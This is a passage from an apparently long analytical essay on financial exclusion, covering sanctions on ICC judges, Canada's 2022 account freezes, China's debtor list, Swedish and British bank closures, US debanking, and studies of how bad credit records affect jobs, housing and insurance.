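Any effect of the sanctions may be easier to see in who is willing to work with the court. One senior official in the prosecutor's office, a Briton whose family lives in the United States, said publicly that it was impossible to stay. Colombia and Tanzania withdrew their candidates in the election of six new judges, and Prost thinks American pressure was probably the reason. But she says the court still gets thousands of applicants for its advertised posts, and one candidate for judge told Prost that the sanctions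 made her want the job more.

### Canada's account freezes

In February 2022, Canada's government used the banks in a similar way against its own citizens. Protesters opposed to COVID-19 rules had filled the centre of Ottawa with trucks and blocked several border crossings. The government declared an emergency and ordered banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and others to stop dealing with anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in the banned gatherings.

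Police gave the banks names, but the banks also had to check for themselves whether the order covered any of their customers. They could freeze an account without a court's permission, and the order protected them from lawsuits for complying. A bank therefore risked more by freezing too few accounts than too many. A freeze could also affect someone who had never been near a protest, such as a spouse who shared a joint account.

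The government ended the emergency after nine days. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring an emergency, but criticised the lack of a clear way for people to regain access to their accounts once they had stopped protesting. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the threshold had not been met and that the declaration was unreasonable. He also held that the financial order had breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, partly because it set no objective standard for freezing an account.

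Having no way off the list is unfair, and it also makes the list less effective at changing what people do. If the government wants people to leave a protest, it has to convince them that leaving will restore access to their money. Someone who goes home and finds the account still frozen has no further reason to obey.

### China's court list

Since 2013, China's Supreme People's Court has kept a public list of people who have not obeyed court judgments, typically by refusing to pay a debt. The courts bar listed people from flying, taking the fastest trains, staying in luxury hotels and sending their children to expensive private schools. Travellers in China buy train and plane tickets with an identity number, so the ticketing software can refuse a listed person without anyone at the railway or airline making a decision.

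China has no national "social credit score", though many people outside the country believe that the government gives every citizen one and uses it to decide who may travel. They confuse the court list with points schemes that some Chinese cities have tried, and with Sesame Credit, a commercial score offered by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. The court list names people who have not paid what a judge ordered them to pay, and it doesn't score them.

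The Chinese restrictions are narrower than the American sanctions. They target expensive spending and fast travel, so a listed debtor can still take a slow train, rent an ordinary room and buy food. The debtor also knows which judgment to obey, and can ask the court to correct a mistaken entry. The restrictions work less well for debtors who have no money. The main list is meant for people who evade payment, but Chinese courts can impose the spending limits on any debtor who misses the deadline. Someone who cannot pay is then in the same position as Karin with the gas supplier, because pressure will not produce the money.

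### Applying the three tests

All three governments wanted something from the people they restricted, and each had the power to lift at least its own restrictions. The cases differ most in how many acceptable options were left:

| Case | Acceptable options gone? | Depends on doing what someone wants? | Can anyone in particular lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC judges | Partly | Yes for the court, less clearly for each judge | Yes, the US government |
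| Canadian protesters | Yes, for those with no other money | Yes, leave the protest | Yes, the government, police and banks |
| Chinese debtors | Mostly not | Yes, obey the judgment | Yes, the court |

Prost can still buy food with a debit card and heat her home. On an objective list of needs like Olsaretti's, she has kept most of the essentials, though a colleague who cannot get health insurance has lost more. Prost could also put up with the losses and go on judging instead of giving in. She plainly finds that option unpleasant, but she has chosen it for more than a year.

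In a statement on 9 October, which Novara Media quotes, the Trump administration promised to put an end to the court unless the court stopped threatening Americans, which has the form of a threat. It is less clear what Prost could do to get off the list, since she cannot undo a ruling from 2020 and her term ends in March 2027. For her the sanctions look more like punishment, though they may still work as a threat to the judges who will decide the next case. The judges allege both purposes in their lawsuit, as Psaledakis (2026) reports in *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*.

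On Nozick's definition, coercion also has to succeed, so if the judges have not changed their conduct, the United States has so far only tried to coerce them. Wertheimer's moral baseline is how well off a person ought to be. A proportionate penalty need not put a Chinese debtor who can pay below that baseline, because he already owes the money. A judge is entitled to decide cases without losing her bank cards over a ruling, though that might change if the court had no right to hear the case, as the United States claims.

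In each of these cases, the coercion began with a decision by officials. Rubio listed Prost by name, the Canadian government decided which gatherings to ban, and a Chinese court orders each debtor to pay. The companies' systems then multiplied the effects of those decisions. A debt collector pursued Prost over a French toll bill without anyone in Washington needing to think about it, and the hotels she could not book had no dispute with her.

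The same systems would act on a listing that OFAC had made by mistake. The person listed might lose the same cards, accounts and transfers as Prost, although the American government wanted nothing from them. This would be domination without direction, because OFAC could correct the entry whenever it chose, but the person could not get off the list by changing their behaviour.

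## What does a person lose when a bank closes or freezes an account?

Banks usually close or freeze an account to avoid a risk, after noticing an odd payment or receiving unclear answers to their questions. Most of the people affected are not on any government's list, and the bank is not trying to change how they live. How much they lose depends mainly on what else in their lives requires a bank account, and in Sweden a great deal does.

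### Losing the account and the login together

BankID, the Swedish login that Karin's is modelled on, had 8.7 million users in 2025, in a country of about 10.6 million people. According to *Bank-id spärras för svenskar* (Habbe, 2026), it gave access to 7,900 services run by companies, public authorities and other organisations. *Payments Report 2025* (Riksbank, 2025) notes that it was also the only electronic identity Swedes could use to authorise payments. A customer whose account closes can lose the login too, unless they have a second one from another bank.

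Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial supervisor, published a survey of nearly 70 banks in November 2026. *Svenska banker stänger över 100 000 konton* (Habbe, 2026) reports that the banks closed about 113,000 payment accounts on their own initiative in 2025 and refused 23,000 applications to open one. Among the most common reasons for closing an account were suspected crime, too little knowledge of the customer, and disuse. The number of closures doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because someone who left an account empty for years loses little when it closes, and some of the other customers were committing fraud.

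Such figures also depend on how carefully banks keep records. Sweden's four largest banks reported 60,851 closures in 2023 and 52,400 in 2024, according to Finansinspektionen's *Uppföljning av bankernas arbete med rätten till betalkonto* (2025). They reported only 941 refused applications in 2023 and 1,618 in 2024. These four banks hold the great majority of Swedish payment accounts, yet the wider survey found about 14 times as many refusals a year later. Either the smaller banks refuse far more people, or the large ones had not been recording most of their refusals.

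Konsumenternas Bank- och finansbyrå, an advice bureau for bank customers that the financial industry funds, received a complaint from someone who had lost all their savings in an investment scam. The bank then closed the victim's account and blocked their BankID. In the bureau's annual report, *Verksamhetsberättelse 2025*, the customer describes great difficulty paying bills, buying food and managing in general without the login.

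The bureau often hears from fraud victims in this position. The bank asks about the payments made during the fraud, decides that it no longer knows the customer well enough to manage the risk of money laundering, and closes the account. The bank may not be able to tell that the customer is a victim, because the account of someone whom criminals have tricked into passing on money can look just like the account of someone who does it for a fee.

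A freeze can do as much damage while it lasts. In many of Konsumenternas Bank- och finansbyrå's cases, the bank froze the whole account, so the customer could not pay for rent, electricity or food. Missed payments can lead to debt collection, eviction or the loss of a mortgage, which may continue to affect the customer after the freeze ends. Customers asked why the bank could not at least allow the rent payment. Some callers expressed severe hopelessness and threatened suicide, according to the bureau's shorter report, *2025 i korthet*.

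Cash offers only a narrow way round. In January 2026 people could pay a bill without a payment account at just 32 places in Sweden, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). It often costs about 80 kronor a bill, as Finansinspektionen's *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2026* (2026) notes. In the notation of the account access graph, paying the electricity bill looks roughly like this:

(bank account AND BankID) OR (cash AND one of 32 places)

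Someone who lives far from those places has no second option in practice.

Banks can also block a BankID without closing the account. Finance Sweden's *Bankernas åtgärder för att motverka bedrägerier* (2025), a presentation by the Swedish bankers' association, states that all the banks can do this but do so sparingly because it is seen as a major restriction. The association wants the state to issue an electronic identity of its own, which would let people keep their access to public services even if they lost their bank.

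### Why the next bank refuses too

Losing one account can make it hard to open another, even though banks compete for customers. One of the bureau's callers had tried several banks since losing an account in January 2025. One bank said that everything looked fine except that it needed account statements for the past year. The caller had no statements because they had been without an account, and the bank concluded that it did not know enough about them to offer an account.

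The first closure removes the evidence that a second bank demands, which creates a feedback loop. This can happen even if the banks share no flag and none of them distrusts the applicant. The bureau reports that people who have lost both an account and a BankID are often asked for such evidence, and that the earliest branch appointment is sometimes weeks or months away.

Svenskar i Världen, an organisation that represents Swedes living abroad, surveyed about 1,100 people for its report *Utlandssvenskarnas erfarenheter av tillgång till grundläggande svenska banktjänster* (2026). Of these, 73.8% had had trouble with a Swedish bank while living abroad, and 27.3% of that group, about 220 people, had lost an account. One had been with Nordea for over 40 years when the bank wrote that it was closing the account, and with it the BankID, because it did not think the customer needed them.

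The organisation spread the survey through its own newsletter, social media and membership, so people with a grievance were more likely to answer, and the percentages cannot describe all of the nearly 700,000 Swedes abroad. But the answers suggest that changing banks does not always solve the problem. Among those with problems, 41.5% named Swedbank, 30.2% Nordea, 25.2% SEB and 21.5% Handelsbanken. The shares total more than 100%, so some people must have had trouble with at least two of these banks. An address abroad, especially outside Europe, seems to make several banks wary of the same person, which would make their decisions correlated. If every bank refuses someone, that person is excluded outright, as Karin would be if no other bank took her.

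### Challenging the decision

A Swede who thinks a closure was wrong can complain to ARN, the National Board for Consumer Disputes. The Riksbank reports that ARN often takes around six months to handle such a case, and the customer may have no account in the meantime. ARN also charges a fee, and the bureau has received complaints from people who worried that they could not get their case heard because, without an account, they had no access to money to pay it.

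In *Ärendereferat 2024-22797*, ARN considered whether a bank had special reasons to close a customer's basic payment account. ARN held that knowing too little about a customer is not enough on its own. A bank has to ask questions clear enough for the customer to understand what information and documents it needs, and should ask again if the answers are inadequate. The bank may have to end the relationship only if it still cannot reasonably detect and stop suspicious transactions.

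This reasoning applies to the bureau's most common complaint. In many of those cases, the customer answered the bank's questions or missed the deadline, and the bank's next message was a closure notice. By ARN's standard, a bank that skipped the follow-up questions acted too soon, even if its suspicion was reasonable. The standard would not protect a customer who repeatedly refuses to explain large cash deposits.

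ARN does not review a bank's decision to block a BankID, because the login is not one of the basic functions that the law attaches to a payment account. The customer can go to court instead, but the loser in an ordinary civil case normally pays both sides' costs. Habbe points out that someone who has just lost money to fraud may find that risk hard to take. The customer can therefore challenge the loss of the account fairly cheaply but not the loss of the login, even though losing the login may have shut them out of more services.

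### Britain's National Fraud Database

In Britain, a bank that closes an account for fraud can also warn other organisations through the National Fraud Database. The database belongs to Cifas, a non-profit whose several hundred members include banks, insurers, phone companies and retailers. A member that believes it has found fraud files a record, usually called a marker, about the person. Other members see it when the person applies for an account, a loan or a phone contract.

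Cifas recorded more than 400,000 cases in 2024. In recent years, more than half of the cases have involved identity fraud, in which a criminal uses somebody else's name. The record then serves partly to protect the victim, so the total is not the number of people whom members accused of fraud.

An accusation requires more than suspicion but less proof than a criminal conviction. The member must have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime. Its evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous enough that it could confidently report the person to the police. No judge checks this beforehand, and the marker normally stays for six years.

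Suppose a student sells a laptop online for £600, and the buyer pays with money stolen from a pensioner. The student withdraws £500 that evening for rent, and the next morning the pensioner's bank reports the theft. The student now looks to their own bank like a money mule, someone who lets criminals pass stolen money through an account. The theft report proves that stolen money arrived, but the standard also requires evidence that the student knew it was stolen. The advert and the messages to the buyer would probably clear the student, but only if the bank asks for them before it files the marker.

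A mistaken marker can go unnoticed for a long time. Banks' general terms tell customers that their data may be shared with fraud databases, but a Cifas member does not have to tell the person when it files a marker. Many people find out only after several refusals, when they ask Cifas for a free copy of their data. They can then complain to the member that filed the marker, to Cifas and, if the member is a bank, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman is free for consumers, so a Briton without an account avoids the obstacle facing a Swede who cannot pay ARN's fee.

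Cifas forbids its members to refuse somebody merely because a marker exists, and expects them to investigate the case. This is an important difference from the example in which five services all obeyed one flag. But a second bank sees the category of the record, not the student's messages, and investigating costs it more than refusing. The protection the rule gives therefore depends on whether the second bank investigates.

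People whom ordinary banks turn away may still qualify for a basic account, which has no fees and no overdraft. Nine of the largest British providers must offer these accounts. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, sent people posing as customers to ask for one. Retail Banker International reports that a third of these experiences were poor or very poor, and that providers did not consistently offer the accounts to people who could benefit, such as those without standard identification.

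### Did banks close accounts for political reasons?

American banks have their own shared record of closed accounts, kept mainly by a company called ChexSystems. The public argument in the United States, however, has been about why banks close accounts. President Trump says that banks have turned away conservatives, including him, and in August 2025 he ordered regulators to investigate. The practice is known as "debanking".

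The order led to a review of the nine largest national banks, covering 2020 to 2025 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review of Large Banks*, 2025). The regulator (OCC, 2025) found that between 2020 and 2023 all nine had made "inappropriate distinctions" between customers because of their lawful business. Some policies restricted certain industries, and others required extra approval before a bank could serve them. At least one bank objected to activities that were legal but contrary to its values.

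The restricted sectors included oil and gas exploration, coal mining and firearms. American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial sectors* adds crypto companies, adult film companies, cigarette manufacturers and political action committees, which raise money for election campaigns. Of these additions, only the committees are political in themselves, and adult film companies have no particular association with conservatives. The list is at least as consistent with a bank protecting its reputation as with one punishing a party.

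The findings therefore support the complaint that banks refused lawful businesses for reasons other than financial risk, but they do not show that a bank closed anyone's personal account because of how they voted. *OCC Flags Debanking Practices at Nine Large Banks* (2025) notes that the agency gave no specific examples of customers. The OCC also still had thousands of documents and consumer complaints to examine, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which the American Bankers Association publishes. The president who ordered the review was a party to the dispute, which is another reason to want named cases before accepting the broader claim.

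The Trump Organization is suing Capital One for closing more than 300 accounts, a decision it blames on politics. In asking the court to dismiss the case, Capital One said it had closed the accounts after an internal investigation that involved its anti-money-laundering experts (Andersen, 2026, *Capital One stängde över 300 konton kopplade till Trump Organization*). This explanation is the bank's argument, not a court finding.

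Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes because the law keeps part of the evidence secret. An American bank that reports a customer to the authorities for suspicious activity is not allowed to tell the customer. The customer receives a letter with little or no explanation, whether the bank suspected money laundering or disliked the customer's opinions. The secrecy stops criminals from learning that a bank has reported them, but it also leaves innocent customers to imagine the worst.

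Political pressure on banks can also come from the government. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that banks had recently and abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 American consumers. Experts believed the banks were responding to the Trump administration's restrictive immigration policies. If they are right, the banks were over-complying, as they do with sanctions. But the total does not show how many of the customers were immigrants, and many of the closures may have resulted from ordinary fraud checks.

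In Britain, the argument began in 2023, when the private bank Coutts decided to close the accounts of Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit. An internal document discussed his political views and whether they fitted the bank's values. A law firm hired by the bank's owner, NatWest, concluded that the decision was lawful and mainly commercial, though the bank had considered other factors. Banks also run extra checks on politicians under money-laundering rules because politicians are exposed to bribery, so a bank can treat a politician differently because of their office rather than their opinions.

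The FCA then asked 34 banks and other payment firms about their closures from July 2022 to June 2023. It reported in September 2023 that the firms' data contained no account closed primarily for the customer's political views. The most common reasons were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. This is good evidence against a large hidden campaign, but the firms were reporting on themselves, and "primarily" excludes closures like Farage's, in which the main reason was commercial and reputation was secondary.

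A bank that closes a gun shop's account to protect its reputation is not coercing the shop, because it wants to avoid being associated with the shop and may not care whether the shop keeps selling guns. The closure can still be unfair, and if several banks do the same, the shop may be unable to do business.

### Why nobody knows how many closures are mistaken

Complaints cannot settle how often banks get it wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that banks close 50,000 accounts that people were using, and that 1,000 wrongly treated customers complain. At least two very different situations would produce that number:

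| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Closed by mistake | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of those customers who complain | 50% | 5% |
| Complaints | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Mistakes made up 4% of the closures in one case and 40% in the other. To tell which case applies, a researcher would need to know how many wrongly treated customers do not complain. In *FI would like to see data on declined bank accounts* (2022), the Swedish supervisor, Finansinspektionen, admitted that it did not know whether the complaints were only a small share of such cases. It has since obtained counts of closures and refusals, but these do not show which decisions were right.

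The Swedish bureau acknowledges that its cases are ones where something has gone wrong, and that many other customers are satisfied with their banks. Its figures can also undercount the people affected. An organisation that calls on behalf of homeless people or asylum seekers may speak for a very large number of people, but the bureau registers one case. Search engines also affect the total. The bureau had almost 1,600 fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, mostly because people asked fewer simple questions, and the drop coincided with the arrival of Google's AI summaries.

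The share of complaints that an ombudsman or disputes board upholds could be higher or lower than the share of all closures and freezes that were mistaken. Customers who know they were laundering money have good reason not to complain, which raises the share upheld. It falls when wrongly treated customers lack the money, language skills or energy to complain. We can't tell from the complaints alone which effect is larger.

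Banks rarely learn what a person loses when they close an account. If a bank wrongly keeps a criminal as a customer, a victim or the police may eventually report the fraud, but an honest customer whose account is wrongly closed leaves, and nothing later proves the bank wrong. A bank that adjusts its software only to the mistakes it can see will tend to become stricter. One remedy would be for an independent reviewer to examine the full evidence in a random sample of closures, including those that nobody disputed.

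### The fraud that closures stop

One argument for closing accounts is that it protects people from fraud. Sweden had just under 143,000 payment frauds in the first half of 2025, about 50% more than in the first half of 2022, according to Finansinspektionen. Losses were nearly 575 million kronor, of which customers bore about 70% and banks and other payment providers about 20%. Losing savings also limits a person's choices, so a bank does not make its customers freer by tolerating fraud to avoid closing accounts.

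Bank transfers accounted for 73% of the stolen money, and every transfer needs an account to receive it. Criminals use front men, who lend or sell the use of their accounts. Closing one of these accounts removes a place to send stolen money, but the front man may be able to open another the next day unless other banks refuse him too. Five Swedish banks therefore share information about suspected front men once a month. Finance Sweden calls the method effective but the process inefficient. This sharing also makes it hard for an honest customer whose bank closed their account by mistake to open one elsewhere.

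Sharing information can also stop fraud without closing accounts. Swedish police and some 30 banks stopped suspected loan frauds worth 1.8 billion kronor in one year, according to *Polisen stoppar lyckad miljardinsats* (Augustin, 2026). The police then ended the cooperation, which angered the banks. The sum is large compared with total payment fraud, but it counts suspected fraud, some of which might not have led to losses.

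It is harder to show how much closures help reduce fraud. The money lost to payment fraud in Sweden halved between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, but the four largest banks closed fewer accounts in 2024 than in 2023. Finansinspektionen thinks the likely causes were greater public awareness and measures such as payment limits and delays. This suggests that banks can cut losses considerably with milder measures. Closures may still help, since the 2023 closure figure included many inactive accounts and Finansinspektionen did not measure the effect of closures separately.

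Closures can even make money laundering harder to detect. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, has warned since 2016 that wrongful closures push people towards less regulated ways of paying (Andersen, 2026, *Bankerna stänger konton*). A bank that questions a customer about a transfer still has a record of it. If the bank closes the account and a friend starts handling the customer's wages in cash, the bank can no longer see where the money goes.

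## Does a bad credit record spread to jobs, housing and insurance?

Karin's bank may lift its freeze within days, but the loan instalment she missed in the meantime can stay on her credit record for years. If employers, landlords and insurers see that record, as lenders do, and turn her away, she will have less money to pay her debts, and her record may get worse. Michael Barrett, a state senator in Massachusetts, complained that the overuse of credit reports "takes you down when you are down".

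This feedback loop is hard to test because people who lose their jobs often fall behind on their bills, so bad credit records and unemployment would go together even if no employer ever looked at a credit report. The most useful studies are natural experiments, in which a rule changes some people's records at a time unrelated to their behavior.

### Who looks at a credit record

Three companies, Equifax, TransUnion and Experian, compile most American credit reports. According to *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019), a report lists a person's loans, any late payments, bankruptcies and tax debts, debts sent to a collection agency, and recent applications for credit. A credit score is a number calculated from this information, usually to predict whether the person will fall at least 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. Fraud markers like those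 in Britain's National Fraud Database are a separate kind of record.

Insurers, utilities, landlords and mobile phone companies typically check a person's credit record before signing a long contract, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016). *Employer Credit Checks* (Corbae and Glover, 2024) cites a 2009 survey in which 60% of American human resources staff said their companies checked the credit of potential employees. Employers see less than lenders do. In the United States they usually receive a report without a score, and in Sweden they learn only whether the person has at least one registered default.

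A bad record mainly affects new contracts. In Finland, a default entry does not affect a lease, phone plan or home insurance policy the person already had, as long as they pay on time, according to Oikeus.fi's *Payment default entry*. Someone with a settled home and job may hardly notice the entry, but someone who has just separated from a partner may need a flat, a phone contract and a better-paid job in the same month.

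### When a bankruptcy disappears from the record

Most Americans who go bankrupt use one of two procedures. Under Chapter 7, they give up any property that the law doesn't protect and no longer owe most of their debts. Under Chapter 13, they keep most of their property and repay part of what they owe over three to five years. Credit bureaus remove the note of a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, known as a flag, after seven years and a Chapter 7 flag after ten.

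Dobbie and colleagues used this gap of three years to measure what a flag does. They calculated:

effect of removal = change for Chapter 13 filers − change for Chapter 7 filers

Both groups live through the same recessions and recoveries, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes their effects. The method assumes that the groups' outcomes would have moved in parallel if all the flags had stayed, and most outcomes did move in parallel in the years before the removal. The credit data covered about 300,000 people and the tax records covered 3.5 million.

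| Outcome for Chapter 13 filers | Before removal | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 594 | +9.4 points in the first year |
| Total credit card limit | $2,784 | +$1,328 after three years |
| Share with a mortgage | 41.0% | +2.0 percentage points in the first year |
| Share in a formal job | 87.5% | −0.2 percentage points after three years |

Lenders responded quickly, but employers hardly responded. Employment fell slightly, though the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.4 percentage points, or four extra people in work for every thousand who lost their flag. Earnings also barely changed. Dobbie and colleagues looked for larger effects among non-white filers and during the weak job market after 2008, but found none.

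They argue this is because an old bankruptcy is useful information for a lender but almost no use to an employer. They followed people whose bankruptcy flags had just been removed, so new lenders and employers could no longer see them. Within three years, these people were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card than people with similar scores who had never gone bankrupt. But they were about as likely as comparable new recruits to be in the same job three years later.

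Employers also tend to check credit late in hiring. In a 2010 survey, only 2% of the employers that ran credit checks ran them at the first screening, while 58% waited until after they had made an offer. By then a manager has met the applicant and has other reasons to hire them. Four in five firms said they had hired somebody whose credit report contained negative information.

### When Sweden deleted defaults earlier

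Bos and colleagues found a much larger effect in Sweden. Until October 2003, the credit registry deleted a default on the last day of the third calendar year after it appeared. The registry then upgraded its computers and began deleting each default exactly three years after the day it appeared, which shortened the wait for some people and not for others:

| Default registered | How long the flag stayed |
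|---|---|
| 1 February 2000 | 3 years and 8 months |
| 1 October 2000 | 3 years |
| 1 February 2001 | 3 years |
| 1 October 2001 | 3 years |

People who default in February may differ from people who default in October, and 2000 may differ from 2001. Bos and colleagues therefore measured the gap between early and late defaulters in each year and compared how the two gaps changed after the flags were removed. The government did not announce the change until 2003, so nobody could have timed a default to benefit from it.

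The sample was 15,232 people who had at some point borrowed from a pawnbroker. Losing the flag an average of 5.5 months earlier raised the share who worked the whole year by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 43%. It also raised yearly wages by about $480, or roughly $1,000 for each full year of earlier deletion. Credit rose only about a quarter as much. The final version, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), attributes a 3-point loss in employment to a full extra year of the flag, which would make the effect per month about half as strong as in the working paper.

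Better access to credit could itself help somebody find work, for instance by paying for a car repair. Bos and colleagues separated this possibility from employer screening by using a difference in what Swedish banks and employers can see. Banks can see how many defaults a person has, while employers see only a flag showing that the person has at least one. After the defaults were deleted, credit rose only for people with many defaults, but employment rose by a similar amount for people with many and people with few. That suggests employers had been rejecting people because of the flag. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people with many defaults may differ in other ways from people with few.

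The flag did the most harm to people who had little else to show an employer. Early deletion clearly helped people with at most 11 years of schooling but did almost nothing for those with more. It also did little for people who had been out of work for most of the previous three years, perhaps because employers already had a reason to turn them down.

### Why the two countries differ

The difference cannot be due to more employers checking credit in Sweden. Companies that ran credit checks on job applicants employed about 37% of the Swedish workforce, while the American survey found checks at 60% of companies. On this basis, the effect should have been larger in the United States.

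Dobbie and colleagues think the flag is a worse sign in Sweden than in the United States. Surveys from 2007 and 2008 found that 20.8% of American households were late on debt payments, while fewer than 1% of Swedish households had fallen behind on a mortgage, and fewer than 1% on another loan. An employer who rejected everyone with payment problems would lose a fifth of applicants in the United States but very few in Sweden. A Swedish employer may also reasonably wonder what is wrong with somebody who has such a rare mark.

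The people in the two studies also differed. Most of the Americans already had a job when their flag disappeared, and a clean record helps most when somebody is applying for one. Fewer than half of the Swedish pawn borrowers worked all year. Their defaults were also about three years old instead of seven, and an employer may care more about recent trouble. All of these differences would make a clean record help the Swedes more, so the two studies cannot show how much each one matters. They also do not show whether a recent default would harm an unemployed American about as much as an unemployed Swede.

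### What happened when states banned the checks

By 2018, eleven American states had restricted employers' use of credit reports. If credit checks keep people unemployed, banning them should help those people find work. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) found that the bans raised the job-finding rate by about 28% among unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses. These people also kept their new jobs for longer.

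Clifford and Shoag (2016) found in *No More Credit Score* that when employers could no longer see credit reports, employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest scores, but people with slightly better scores, people under 22 and Black workers did relatively worse. Employers asked for more education and experience instead, and a 20-year-old with a clean credit record may have neither.

In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) found that bans on employers' credit checks lowered Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by 3 percentage points and made Black recruits 4 percentage points more likely to lose a new job involuntarily. They attribute this mainly to employers' other screening methods, such as interviews, which are much less accurate for Black applicants than for white ones. A credit report may hold many Black applicants back, but it also corrects interviewers' misjudgements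 of those with good credit.

Job vacancies also fell, by 5.5%, in the occupations covered by bans on employer credit checks, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortes, Glover and Tasci, 2022).

Dobbie and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence because most of the bans came close to the Great Recession, when employment was changing sharply for other reasons. They studied people who had gone bankrupt four to six years earlier and found no effect. This doesn't contradict Friedberg and colleagues, who studied people with recent money problems. A ban hides recent missed payments as well as old bankruptcies, and it may be the missed payments that put employers off.

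Corbae and Glover modeled how credit records and employment affect each other. In their model, more patient workers tend to repay their debts and be more productive. Employers can't see productivity before hiring, so they use credit as a clue and create more jobs for people with good records. An unemployed worker with a bad record takes longer to find a job, and can't improve the record without one. Banning employer credit checks removes this trap, but in the model it shortens unemployment by only 13 days on average for less productive workers and lengthens it by two days for more productive ones. If the model is roughly right, the trap exists but lasts weeks rather than years for most people.

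### Renting a home

Most American landlords use some form of screening technology, and the share could be as high as 90%, according to Shelterforce (2025), a housing publication. The software combines credit history with income, criminal record and past evictions. Many products give the landlord only a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, so a landlord who sees a "no" can't tell whether the applicant wrecked an apartment or missed a credit card payment during an illness.

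Credit rules can exclude tenants even when the government pays much of the rent. The United States subsidises rent for more than 2.5 million households through housing vouchers. *Choice denied* (So, Gade and Hangen, 2025) compared landlords' published criteria with survey data on household finances. It found that voucher holders generally had enough income, but that rules on credit scores, bankruptcy and debt might exclude about one in ten. This estimate assumes that landlords apply their rules strictly, and is not a count of actual refusals.

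Evidence from Sweden again comes closer to showing cause and effect. Bos and colleagues found that deleting bad credit records earlier made people who did not own a home 1.6 percentage points more likely to move house. The result is statistically weak, and some of these people may have moved because they had found a job.

Limiting what landlords can see has had a side effect similar to the employer bans. Minneapolis has barred landlords from screening applicants by credit score since June 2020 (McKay and Leo, 2023, *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening*). Before and after the change, Gorzig and Rho, in *The Impact of Renter Protection Policies on Rental Housing Discrimination*, sent landlords fictitious emails under names that suggested different ethnic backgrounds. Discrimination against African American and Somali American men increased, both over time and relative to neighbouring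 St. Paul. The policy also restricted the use of eviction histories, background checks and minimum incomes, so the rise may have little to do with credit scores.

### Paying more for insurance

Insurers rarely need to refuse people with bad credit, because they can charge them more. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 million American home insurance policies. In 2024, homeowners in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid about $550, or 24%, more a year than those in the highest fifth for the same coverage, and their houses' exposure to storms and fires did not explain the difference. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), a campaign group, puts the penalty for a low score at 99%. The 24% figure is the better guide to what a low score costs homeowners, because it comes from premiums they actually paid and takes disaster risk into account.

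In June 2021, Washington State banned insurers from using credit scores to set premiums, but a court overturned the ban that October. Under the ban, homeowners with low scores paid about $175 a year less, and those with high scores paid about $100 more. This removed around 70% of the gap between their premiums, but the gap soon returned. Insurers have a reason to charge people with low scores more, since areas with lower average scores have more claims. This may be because people without savings have to claim for damage that others would pay for themselves.

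The same homeowners also pay more for their mortgages. Blonz and colleagues estimate that, compared with a person with a credit score of 800, a person with a score of 620 pays extra interest equal to about 0.4% of the mortgage balance each year, and about the same amount extra for insurance. On a $200,000 mortgage, that is about $800 for each, or $1,600 a year. The two charges add up, but they would compound only if one led to further harm, for example if the extra insurance cost made the household miss a payment.

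### Does the loop keep going?

The loop continues only if the reactions of employers and insurers damage the record further. In Dobbie and colleagues' data, the credit score advantage from losing the flag shrank from 9.4 points in the first year to 5.5 in the second and 2.2 in the third. If the loop affected most people, the advantage should have grown, because a small improvement in the record would have led to further improvements.

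The insurance evidence also suggests that the loop is weak. Washington's ban had no detectable effect on whether homeowners fell behind on their mortgages, although it was probably too short to reveal a slow effect. Insurers mostly use the score from when the owner took out the mortgage and don't update it automatically. So a new missed payment doesn't necessarily raise the premium, but an owner whose credit has recovered may keep paying the old surcharge until they ask for a new price.

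The best evidence of lasting harm comes from Sweden. People whose flags were removed earlier were still about 3 percentage points more likely to have some wage income the following year, when the other group's flags were gone too. A few extra months with a flag can thus keep somebody out of work even after the flag is gone. Bos and colleagues did not show the last step of the loop, in which these people default again.

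Landlords may strengthen this loop in future by reporting rent payments to credit bureaus. A TransUnion survey cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that 13% of renters had their payments reported in 2025. Reporting helps tenants who pay on time build a credit record, but if a tenant loses a job and pays late, it adds another entry that the next landlord can see.

None of these studies counts how many people lost a job, a home and affordable insurance because of the same credit record. Dobbie and colleagues measured credit and employment in separate datasets. Blonz and colleagues linked mortgages to insurance for the same households but had no data on their jobs. Bos and colleagues came closest by following credit, work and house moves for the same people. They estimated that moves accompanied by a change in employment status could explain at most about a quarter of the effect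 on jobs. But separate average effects on jobs, housing and insurance cannot show whether the losses fell on the same few people or on different ones.

Most people with a bad record still have acceptable options. With a bankruptcy on file, 87.5% of the American filers had a formal job, and an insurance surcharge causes hardship without excluding them from cover. But an unemployed person who has recently defaulted and whose lease is ending may have no acceptable options. In Sweden, repaying the debt would not help them at once, because the default stays visible for three years regardless. No single company can restore their options, because each employer and landlord decides separately. Under the three tests, they face plain exclusion, although a legislature could shorten it by changing how long records last.

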